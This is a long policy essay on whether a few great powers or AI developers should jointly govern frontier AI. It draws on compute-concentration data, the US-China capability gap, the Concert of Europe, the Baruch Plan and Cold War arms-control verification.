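# Governing frontier AI through a few great powers or a few developers

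## What joint rule by a few means, and who holds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build these models, and no international body has authority over what they build. Several proposals would give that authority to a small group: the United States and China together, a coalition of democracies led by the United States, or the leading developers themselves. Supporters see such a group as a middle way between an uncontrolled race and a world government. Critics object that a few parties would decide for everyone else without their consent. The strength of each view depends on the kind of group proposed and on how few actors can actually build frontier AI.

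### Condominium, concert and club

A condominium is joint rule by two or more great powers over matters that also affect others, who have no equal say. International lawyers use the word for a territory that two states govern together. Britain and France ran the New Hebrides, the Pacific islands that are now Vanuatu, this way from 1906 to 1980, with two administrations and two police forces. The islanders had no comparable voice in either administration.

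A concert is a looser arrangement in which great powers consult regularly and settle disputes by agreement, while each keeps its own territory, army and policy. The standard example is the Concert of Europe, which grew out of the Congress of Vienna in 1815. Müller, in *The Concert of Europe*, credits it with preventing war between great powers from 1815 to 1854 and again from 1871 to 1914. Since nobody expects a modern concert to copy the nineteenth-century one, Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, treats the concert as an ideal type, a simplified model to compare real cases with.

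A club is a small group of states or firms that sets its own rules and decides who may join. The G7, a group of rich democracies, admitted Russia in the 1990s and excluded it in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. Governments outside the group had no vote on either decision. The word also suits AI developers, because companies can form a club as easily as states can.

These arrangements can be ordered by how much authority stands above the individual state. An open race has none, and every state and company builds what it can. Small-group rule comes next, since a few parties limit themselves, others, or both. A universal treaty goes further. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, places the same prohibition on all its members, which include almost every state. World government is at the far end, along with other forms of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order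 with one decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival. A single dominant state or an AI system in that position would also qualify.

A singleton, a small group and an open race do not fall neatly along a line. An open race could end in a singleton if the winner gained an advantage that no rival could match. Researchers at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describe such an advantage as the key goal of the American-Chinese competition. A condominium whose two members never disagreed about AI would also be hard to distinguish from a singleton, at least for people in a third country. A small group that starts as a middle way may therefore not remain one.

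### What great powers claim, and what they owe

Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations, gave the best-known account of why a few strong states might properly run things for the rest. His book *The Anarchical Society* starts from the fact that states live in some kind of order even though they have no government above them. In the chapter *The Great Powers and International Order*, Bull (1977) asks what part the great powers play in producing that order.

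Bull's definition of a great power requires both military strength and recognition. Great powers are in the front rank of military strength and comparable in status, members of what he called a "club with a rule of membership". As Morris explains in *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, Bull also required that other states recognise the great powers as having "certain special rights and duties", and that their own leaders and peoples see them that way.

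*Contemporary Great Power Relations* lists the privileges and duties of great powers. They enjoy spheres of influence, privileged positions in international organisations, and the role of setting the diplomatic agenda. In return, they have a duty to manage crises, show restraint toward one another, and lead on dangers that threaten international society as a whole. The permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, with their veto, are the clearest modern example of the privileges. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts that when delegates settled the Council's voting rules in 1945, the Australian foreign minister H. V. Evatt led a group of states that tried and failed to limit the veto. The contradiction they pointed to, between the sovereign equality of states and special privileges for a few, remains.

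A critic at E-International Relations challenges Bull's account of the two roles of great powers, which are to manage their relations with one another and to exploit their preponderance over everyone else. If managing relations means keeping a balance of power, the critic argues, then great-power management adds nothing to the balance of power. If exploiting preponderance means that the strong get their way, then Bull's international society looks just like the realist world of raw capabilities that he wanted to improve on. This is a serious worry for AI because, if the critic is right, the talk of duties would be a polite description of what the United States and China were going to do anyway.

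Morris's history of the planning for the United Nations offers a partial answer. Borrowing from the scholar Ian Clark, he distinguishes a horizontal axis, along which the great powers deal with each other, from a vertical one, along which they deal with the rest. Coercion is of little use on the horizontal axis because the great powers are roughly equal in strength, so they have to accept one another as equals, see some common interest and be willing to compromise. Relations on the vertical axis can vary much more. The strong may simply compel the weak, or compel them but account for what they do. They may provide enough order that the weak think it worth their loss of freedom, or they may hold an authority that the weak regard as rightful. Roosevelt began with "peace by dictation", in which the great powers would keep order unencumbered by any international organisation. Between 1941 and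 1944, Morris argues, the American, British and Soviet leaders came to see, in varying degrees, that keeping the peace would also take recognition from the other states. This is a large part of why the United Nations has a general membership at all, although the great powers kept their veto.

To survive, a group governing frontier AI would need its members to keep their commitments to one another (the horizontal axis) and everyone else to have reason to tolerate the group (the vertical axis). An arrangement could do well on one axis and badly on the other.

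### Few can build, so few must agree

The basic argument for governing AI through a small group is that only a few actors can build frontier systems, so an agreement among them would cover nearly all of the danger. An agreement that left any of them out would cover little, however many other countries signed. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, takes a similar view in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), writing that the hard problems of AI oversight will require the direct involvement of both dominant players. Adding another hundred and ninety governments slows the negotiation, and few of them have a frontier developer to restrain.

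Computing power is the easiest part of the premise to measure. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents in its chapter on research and development. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. According to the report, capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of it.

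*Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from the research institute Epoch AI, used customs records in October 2026 to estimate where AI chips have gone. It estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, of GPU clusters in May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent. The methods differ, so the two figures for China don't show that its share fell.

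AI compute is still more concentrated when counted by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data do not capture every owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American cloud firms. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute China has. The width of that range matters for any plan to police AI through chips.

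According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers rent the chips on which they train and run their models. The top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI finds that their share is growing. A group of developers would therefore control the leading models without owning most of the hardware they run on. If cloud companies governed instead, they would own the hardware, but only Google and one or two others would also have leading models.

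Chip production is the most concentrated stage. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The two governments that would run an American-Chinese condominium therefore both depend on Taiwan, whose status is their most dangerous dispute, though not equally. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

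Models are more evenly split between the United States and China, and few come from anywhere else. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's model database by country, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The Stanford survey also found that companies, rather than universities or governments, produced over 90 percent of the notable frontier models of 2025.

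The premise that only a few actors hold frontier AI is sound in 2026, but it is weaker for models just behind the frontier. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) than xAI's Grok 4, but matches it on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful pruning and selection of the data. If models as capable as last year's frontier become cheap to build, the number of actors who can build a dangerous one depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. A group of two or five may police the most capable models while less capable ones, which others can build, are already dangerous.

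The premise also takes little account of other countries. Subtracting the American and Chinese shares from Epoch's total leaves them about 18 percent of AI compute, which is more than China has. This compute is scattered, and American cloud companies probably own a good part of it. Still, a rule that stopped training in the United States and China would make it much more valuable, and the group would need some control over it.

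### How far ahead is the United States?

A group of two countries makes more sense if they are close in AI capability, since a country far ahead has less reason to share control. The published figures on the size of the gap seem to flatly contradict one another.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump, speaking to reporters at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, claimed a US lead over China of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. In April 2026, Stanford HAI had declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead as of March. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag for open models at about four months.

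The Stanford number comes from Arena, a website on which people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A model's score rises when it wins and falls when it loses. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, CIW reports. That is a difference of 39 points, and 39 is 2.7 percent of 1,464. But a percentage is a poor way to state it. Scores of this kind follow the system that ranks chess players, in which only the difference between two scores means anything. One could add a thousand points to every model, and no vote would change, while the "gap" shrank to 1.6 percent. What the 39 points do tell us is how often the better model should win:

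P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Leaving ties aside, people would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That is close, though it is a real edge.

The 39-point gap can be roughly converted into time. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading American model in May 2023, GPT-4, had a little over 1,300 points. The top American score therefore rose by around 200 points in 34 months, or about six a month, and at that pace a gain of 39 points takes between six and seven months. This estimate is weak because progress has been uneven and Arena's scale can shift as new models join, but it shows that a 2.7 percent gap in points can correspond to a lag of half a year.

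Epoch's four-month figure measures a different lag, the time open models take to match what the best closed models could already do, wherever either was made. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. People use this lag as a stand-in for China's because, as Werbach notes, the leading Chinese laboratories publish their best models while American laboratories mostly publish weaker ones. The figure would miss any stronger model that a Chinese company kept to itself.

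Trump named no measure, so nobody can check his figure. He may have had in mind systems that the laboratories had not released, which no public ranking covers, or chips, where the American advantage is far larger than Arena scores suggest. The March comparison was also half a year old when he spoke, a long time in this field. Arena may also understate the gap between models, because voters on a chat site may not notice a difference that shows only in long and difficult work. Most of the evidence suggests that China's best public models trail by some months, and that its capacity to run and improve them at scale trails by much more. A single release can erase a lead in models but not a lead of 72 percent to 10 in compute, and the compute lead matters more to a bargain over who may build what.

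### Forbidding and building

"Joint control of AI" can mean two different powers. A group may claim the power to set a limit on AI development and hold everyone to it, perhaps including its own members. Or it may claim the power to develop the most advanced systems itself, by pooling chips, researchers and money, and to decide how to use them.

The power to forbid works only if every actor able to cross the limit has joined the agreement or can be made to comply with it. Rivals therefore have to join, and members have to check on one another. But Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. Members do not have to share technology, though, and each can keep its secrets if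 it can show that it is not doing what the agreement forbids.

A group that builds frontier AI together does not need its rivals to join. Allies may pool their resources precisely to stay ahead of a country they have left out, and they need no inspectors there as long as they really are ahead. But they must trust each other far more than the members of a group that only forbids development, because they have to decide where to put the machines, who holds the weights and who gives the orders. They also end up with the system itself and whatever power comes with it. States outside the project then face neighbours who have the technology, whereas under a ban the members give up what they deny to others.

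A group could claim both powers, building AI systems itself and forbidding everyone else to build them. Of the arrangements between an open race and a singleton, this combination is the closest to a singleton.

In the same remarks to reporters, Trump rejected both a joint limit, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a joint project, saying he "would rather not integrate". CBS News reports that he and Xi did agree on a channel for AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November, neither of which requires either country to stop anything or share a model.

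## The Concert of Europe

The core of the Concert of Europe was also a promise to keep meeting, though its founders had just won a war together and had agreed to fight again if necessary. On 20 November 1815, five months after Waterloo, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Quadruple Alliance. They agreed to keep Napoleon's family off the French throne, and each promised 60,000 men if France attacked the allied army of occupation. In Article VI they also agreed that their sovereigns or ministers would meet "at fixed periods" to discuss their common interests and the measures that would best keep the peace of Europe.

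### Rules without an organisation

The Concert had no permanent staff and almost no written procedure. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes 2017), a RAND Corporation survey of the historical literature, reduces the Concert to four rules. The great powers had a special status, and they alone were responsible for peace. None of them could change Europe's borders without the others' consent, or at least without consulting them. They would take disputes to meetings. They would favour only conservative, non-revolutionary governments. This last rule is harder to find in the treaties, and it soon divided the powers.

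The treatment of France shows the rules at their best. The allies could have occupied the country until 1820, but at Aix-la-Chapelle in the autumn of 1818 they agreed to leave by the end of November, with France to pay a final 265 million francs. On 4 November they invited the Duke of Richelieu, the French foreign minister, to join their deliberations, and he accepted eight days later. On 15 November the five powers signed a protocol, which Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, printed with the other papers the following February. From then on, they would arrange each meeting as the need arose. They would discuss the affairs of other states only if those states formally asked, and those states would have the right to take part.

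Lascurettes counts 26 meetings in the Concert's history, most of them conferences of ambassadors. Fewer than ten brought together sovereigns or foreign ministers. The great powers also came to accept that none of them should be openly humiliated, and they deferred to one another in certain regions, such as to Britain in the Low Countries and to Austria in northern Italy. At its partners' urging, Russia repeatedly refrained from exploiting the Ottoman Empire's weakness.

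### Troppau and the limits of the alliance

In January 1820 Spanish army officers rebelled and forced their king to restore a constitution. The Russian tsar wanted the allies to respond together. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, set out his objections in a state paper of 5 May, and Britain sent part of it to the other four courts. In the extract in Hansard, the cabinet advises against any meeting of sovereigns because it would alarm the Spaniards.

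In *Castlereagh's State Paper of 1820*, excerpted by The Age of George III, Castlereagh wrote that the allies had united to free Europe from French military rule and to protect the settlement that followed, never "as an Union for the Government of the World". He rejected the idea of allied jurisdiction over any political event that might one day become dangerous. Britain would act against an actual danger to Europe but not on "abstract and speculative Principles of Precaution". He added that a government as dependent on popular support as Britain's could not act otherwise.

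A revolution in Naples that July made the argument urgent. Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau in Silesia in the autumn, while Britain and France sent little more than observers. In the Troppau Protocol, the three eastern powers declared that a state lost its place in the European alliance if it changed its government by a revolution that threatened others, and they pledged to bring such a state back, by force if necessary. At Laibach (now Ljubljana) in 1821 they abolished the Neapolitan constitution, and an Austrian army restored the old regime.

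This was hard to reconcile with the promise made at Aix-la-Chapelle, but the powers got around it by inviting the king of Naples to Laibach, where he disowned the constitution he had sworn to defend. Naples therefore took part formally, though its parliament had no say. The great powers decided who counted as the state, and therefore who had the right to be heard.

In the reply that Lascurettes quotes, Castlereagh accepted that a power might act against a revolution that directly threatened it, which covered Austria in Italy, but he rejected a general right to intervene against revolutions as the basis of an alliance. He also tried to limit the quarrel. In the circular despatch that Hansard printed in February 1821, he told British envoys to say that the disagreement would not disturb the harmony of the alliance on any other subject. A British declaration in the Troppau protocols, which the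 Austrian Academy of Sciences has published, praises the "friendly and conciliatory spirit" of the discussions. Diplomats write such things whatever they think, but here it was roughly true. Britain's dissent did not help the Neapolitans, and the powers never settled their difference over revolutions, but they kept working together on other matters.

### Belgium

The Belgian crisis was a harder test, because a revolution had broken up part of the 1815 settlement. At Vienna the powers had joined the Belgian provinces to the Dutch kingdom as a barrier against France, but in August 1830 the Belgians revolted. France, which had just had its own revolution, sympathised with them, while the eastern powers favoured the Dutch king, William I. William asked the five powers for help, and their representatives began meeting in London that November.

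He did not get the help he wanted. By 20 December the conference had accepted that Belgium would be independent, and in January 1831 it set the terms of separation: a border, a division of the debt, and permanent neutrality for Belgium, guaranteed by the five powers. The powers also promised to seek no territory, exclusive influence or separate advantage for themselves. Within two weeks the Belgian congress tested that promise by electing a son of the French king, Louis-Philippe, as king of the Belgians. Lord Palmerston, by then the British foreign secretary, warned that this could mean war, and Louis-Philippe declined the crown on his son's behalf. In June the Belgians chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, whom Britain could accept.

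William invaded in August 1831 and routed the Belgian army. French troops drove him back, then withdrew under British pressure. The conference drew up new terms, the Twenty-Four Articles, which were worse for Belgium, and told both sides that they were final. Belgium signed. William refused, so in 1832 a French army besieged the Dutch garrison in the citadel of Antwerp while British and French ships blockaded the Dutch coast. The eastern powers disliked this but did not resist it. William held out until 1838. Under the treaties of April 1839, Belgium had to hand over parts of Limburg and Luxembourg. It had governed these areas for most of the decade, and their deputies sat in its parliament.

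The powers managed the crisis well. All five avoided a war over one of the most valuable parts of Europe despite their opposed sympathies, and Belgium's neutrality lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. The Belgians got a state, which they might well not have got from a war. But they did not choose its borders, they could not make alliances, and a foreign conference had in effect vetoed their first choice of king. The conference was open about claiming this authority, declaring in February 1831 that each nation had its rights, but that Europe had rights too.

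### Did the Concert change how states behaved?

Political scientists disagree about whether the Concert's rules produced this restraint. Robert Jervis's *From Balance to Concert* (1985) starts from a problem in game theory in which each state gains by exploiting the others' restraint, but all lose if every state does so. Jervis argued that a long war against a would-be conqueror changes the payoffs, because the winners see war as more damaging and have more to gain from staying together. He added that regular consultation helps them notice cheating early. He expected the effect to weaken as the memory of the war faded, so war-weariness is part of his explanation of the Concert rather than an alternative to it.

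The historian Paul Schroeder made the boldest claim in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), arguing that two decades of war had taught statesmen that the old competition for advantage was ruinous, and that they adopted new rules in response. His main evidence, in a passage that Lascurettes quotes, is that nineteenth-century statesmen could repeatedly reach agreed outcomes in critical disputes, which had no parallel in the eighteenth century. Jennifer Mitzen, in *Power in Concert* (2013), puts more weight on the meetings, arguing that governments that had publicly committed themselves to managing Europe together had to justify their conduct to one another in those terms. She points out that the victors added an article on consultation because they did not trust the new borders alone to keep the peace.

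The political scientist Dan Lindley calls the other camp "Concert pessimists". They hold that, if the Concert worked at all, it worked because skilled diplomats knew how to play power politics. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) gives a precise version of a related view, in which states wanted much the same things as before and only their incentives changed. Territory was the main source of power, and the victors at Vienna divided it roughly in line with military strength, so the strong were content. Any power that wanted more would have had to take territory that mattered to several others, which had both a reason to resist and the means to inflict losses. Slantchev calls this a self-enforcing equilibrium because no power could do better by breaking the settlement alone, so nobody needed an organisation to enforce it.

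Rendall's *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (2006) takes a position between the two. It argues that the balance of power did much to restrain Russia, Prussia and especially France, but that all three also passed up gains that greedier states would have pursued. One of its cases is the quarrel over Poland and Saxony at the Congress of Vienna. In late 1814 Russia had Prussia on its side, many British troops were still fighting in America, and Britain had not yet committed itself to Austria and France. French diplomats estimated that Austria and Russia had about 300,000 men each and Prussia half as many. Russia had a fair chance of winning a war for mastery of the continent but did not start one.

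That is good evidence against the idea that states always grab what they can. It is weaker evidence for the Concert, because the crisis came before Article VI existed, and Rendall credits cautious leaders and moderate regimes. Belgium doesn't settle the matter either. Louis-Philippe refused the Belgian throne on his son's behalf after a promise of self-denial, as Schroeder and Mitzen would expect, but also after a British threat of war, as Slantchev would expect. The safest reading is that the meetings helped powers that already had strong reasons to avoid war find terms they could all accept. There is much less evidence that meetings could have created those reasons.

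### When it ended

Some scholars end the Concert in the early 1820s, when its members split over revolutions and Castlereagh killed himself (1822), but that date does not fit well with the powers' joint settlement of Belgian independence in the 1830s. Others extend it to 1914 because ambassadors kept meeting and settling disputes, although members fought each other in the Crimean War, the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Lascurettes places the end between 1848 and 1856, and the Crimean War is the main reason to agree with him.

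That war grew out of a dispute between France and Russia over Christian holy places in the Ottoman Empire, the kind of quarrel that the Concert had contained before. In the summer of 1853 diplomats in Vienna drafted a compromise, and the tsar accepted it. The Ottoman government insisted on changes, and by October it was at war with Russia. Britain and France joined the Ottoman side in 1854. The great powers had drafted the compromise without the state it concerned, and this time that state was strong enough to refuse. After the war, the victors banned Russia from keeping a navy on the Black Sea. The Concert had avoided humiliating France in this way, and the ban gave Russia a reason to want the settlement overturned.

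Lascurettes regards the war as a symptom. In his account, the revolutions of 1848 drove Metternich, the Austrian minister and the last of the founders, from power and brought in leaders who answered more directly to their publics and found it harder to justify sacrifices for a foreign autocrat. Slantchev emphasizes the loss of credible threats rather than the usual liberalism and nationalism. If Lascurettes is right, the Concert held together partly because so few people could influence it. He advises modern leaders who want a concert either to win over their publics or to shield the talks from them. The second course would leave even member states' citizens with little say.

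### Who paid

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls the Concert's hierarchy "legalised hegemony". He means an order, which he dates from Vienna, in which a few great powers treat each other as equals and hold special privileges over other states. Law and the acceptance of smaller states give those privileges a standing that force alone would not. The concept is close to Hedley Bull's idea of great powers with rights and duties, but Simpson focuses on how the hierarchy affects the legal equality of states. He distinguishes it from another kind of inequality, in which the powers deny a state full membership because of how it governs itself. The London Conference is an example of legalised hegemony, while at Troppau the eastern powers also claimed that they could judge a state's form of government.

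The Poles did worst. At Vienna the powers confirmed the division of their country and gave most of the Duchy of Warsaw to the tsar as a kingdom. The Poles rebelled in November 1830, and Russia crushed them. The London Conference, which was arranging independence for the Belgians at the time, did not take up the Polish case. The old republics of Genoa and Venice went to Piedmont and Austria respectively. Saxony kept its king but lost half its territory to Prussia.

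Defenders of the Concert can reply that it protected small states. Schroeder thought that small states had never been so safe from conquest as they were between 1815 and 1848, and Lascurettes cites data in which no European state died between 1815 and 1859. That figure depends on what counts as a state, since Austria annexed the Free City of Cracow in 1846 with Russian and Prussian consent. Still, a small state with an old dynasty and no revolution was safer under the Concert than it had been in the eighteenth century. Outsiders benefited considerably, but mostly those whose governments the great powers approved of.

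### A new concert

In March 2021 Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Charles Kupchan of Georgetown University proposed a modern concert in *Foreign Affairs*. As the New Statesman (2021) summarised it, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States would form a steering group. *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, their shorter statement on the Council's website, calls such a concert the most realistic way to advance world order.

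Majalla republished an exchange between them and their critics. Nicu Popescu of the European Council on Foreign Relations observed that the original Concert kept its members at peace with each other for only 38 years, compared with 43 for the Cold War. He doubted that China would have joined in sanctions on Russia over Ukraine in 2014. His most interesting objection is that diplomacy worked in the nineteenth century because members could credibly threaten to fight one another, which nuclear powers can hardly do. Slantchev's account of the Concert supports this argument. But nuclear weapons also give great powers a reason to avoid war that Metternich never had, so a modern concert might depend less on the threat of war.

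Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford preferred to strengthen the G20, where middle-sized members can mediate between the largest. They thought six seats left too little room to manoeuvre. Stewart Patrick, who worked for Haass at the Council, called the proposal "seductive but ultimately unpersuasive".

Haass and Kupchan accepted the charge that the old Concert put the major powers ahead of weaker states. They replied "that's the point", because such groups work when only the necessary states attend, and said they would gladly take another 38 years without a major war. The new body would support existing alliances and institutions without replacing them, and could include other states when a subject called for it. These limits make the proposal less risky but also less ambitious. Kupchan has since moved towards a network of high-level coordinating councils, which Georgetown SFS's *The global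 order is breaking down, but what comes next?* describes as a "concert system".

Neither side had a settled test for membership. A study group that included Lascurettes proposed one with eight indicators, such as territory, population, military spending and service on the Security Council. Ten members met at least five, among them Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. None of the indicators covers technology. A concert for AI that used this test would include several members with no frontier developer and leave out Taiwan, despite its chip industry.

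### What carries over to AI

Of the Concert's features, its small number of players applies best to frontier AI. An agreement would need the United States and China above all, whereas the Belgian settlement needed five countries. It is also encouraging that Britain and Russia managed crises together despite opposing ideas about revolution, so the United States and China would not need to share a political system. Lascurettes thinks it helped that the powers agreed on procedure before substance, and that meeting regularly on many subjects let them trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

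Secrecy is the worst problem. Everyone could see an army crossing the Belgian border, and ambassadors had time to respond, but a developer can train a much better model and use it internally for months before any outsider knows. Jervis's and Slantchev's explanations both depend on powers seeing a challenge in time to oppose it. Chips and data centres are more like territory, since they are large, slow to build and possible to count roughly. A concert that bargained over them would be more like Vienna than one that bargained over what models can do.

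The speed of AI development makes this worse. The division of territory at Vienna satisfied the strong powers because it matched their relative strength, which changed slowly. Even so, the Concert failed to cope with the rise of Prussia, which took decades. In AI, a division that both sides accept one year may look absurd to one of them the next. Governments also have less direct control over most frontier models than the tsar had over his army, because companies own them. A government can promise restraint only if it can impose it on companies at home.

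Castlereagh's objection to precaution may be the hardest to overcome. He was willing to join his allies against an actual danger, but not to give them authority over possible ones. Much of the case for controlling frontier AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A group that waited for an actual danger might act too late, but one that acted earlier would be claiming the kind of authority that divided the Concert within five years of its founding.

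## Superpower arms control and the non-proliferation bargain

In 1946 the United States proposed that kind of precautionary authority over atomic energy. No other country had the bomb, and the United States had about nine. The Soviet Union refused. Over the next half-century the two rivals agreed on much narrower limits, and also agreed that almost no other country should have nuclear weapons. Their record is the closest precedent for an American-Chinese arrangement on AI.

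### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought an agency that had fallen behind in the science would not recognise misuse. International ownership would also make inspection easier, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would know it was illegal without having to work out what it was for.

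Much of this came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of that March, which was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch added swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but then complained in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic". They had a point, because punishing a great power for building bombs probably meant war, whatever the voting rules.

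The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when an adequate system of control was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he wanted a convention against producing, possessing or using nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it only afterwards, and he would not give up the veto. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, cabled home that the Soviet proposal also required the destruction of existing stocks, which only the United States had.

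Moscow had good reasons to dislike Baruch's version. During the transition, America would keep its bombs while foreign inspectors surveyed Soviet mines and factories. Most governments on the commission were closer to Washington, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote about its conduct. Even after America gave up its bombs, its scientists would have the experience of building them. Stalin preferred to have his own bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 and wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. It therefore made sense to criticise the plan while offering a coherent alternative. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes a November 1946 cable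 in which the foreign minister, Molotov, suggests adding an international control body to the Soviet proposal. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, would create the body.

In December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

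Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons for newer technologies from the Baruch Plan of 1946. One lesson is that it is hard to persuade the side that is behind to stop first and trust the leader to give up its advantage later. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946, but it has so much less computing power that it could still see a freeze as keeping it permanently in second place.

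### What the two rivals did agree

The agreements that succeeded required much less. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to install the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. The agreement limited no weapons and required no inspectors. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to a damaged US ship and not to the fighting. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a similar channel for AI incidents.

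The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed on-site inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union, which feared espionage, offered three at most. Each side could detect most of the banned kinds of test from outside the other's territory, with air samples, seismometers and satellites. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

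Limits on the weapons themselves came nine years later, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites with at most 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The reasoning was that a country with good missile defences might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through them. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, and the ceilings at sea were 710 and 950 respectively. The freeze did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries' arsenals kept growing because they fitted more warheads.

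Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each country monitored the other with its own satellites and listening posts, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide anything from it. This worked fairly well. In 1983, for example, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

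*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. A government may therefore sign a limit partly to gain an advantage over its rival, and the limit can still be useful to both. That government may also withdraw when the advantage shifts. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was too weak to impose much of a penalty.

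### Inspection that shows too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the superpowers agreed on so little else because inspections can give the inspecting side a military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal must reveal enough to expose cheating without making that advantage too great, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. On this account, the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.

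The two political scientists set this out in a model in which state B may arm in secret while state A watches. If A has to rely on its own intelligence, a deal is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the total value a deal saves for the two states, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if its arming succeeds and becomes public (probability λ in each period), or if the attempt fails but A detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is what B hopes to gain. W is what a conflict would be worth to B once it had the new arms, V is what B could expect after the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of arming. δ discounts the future.

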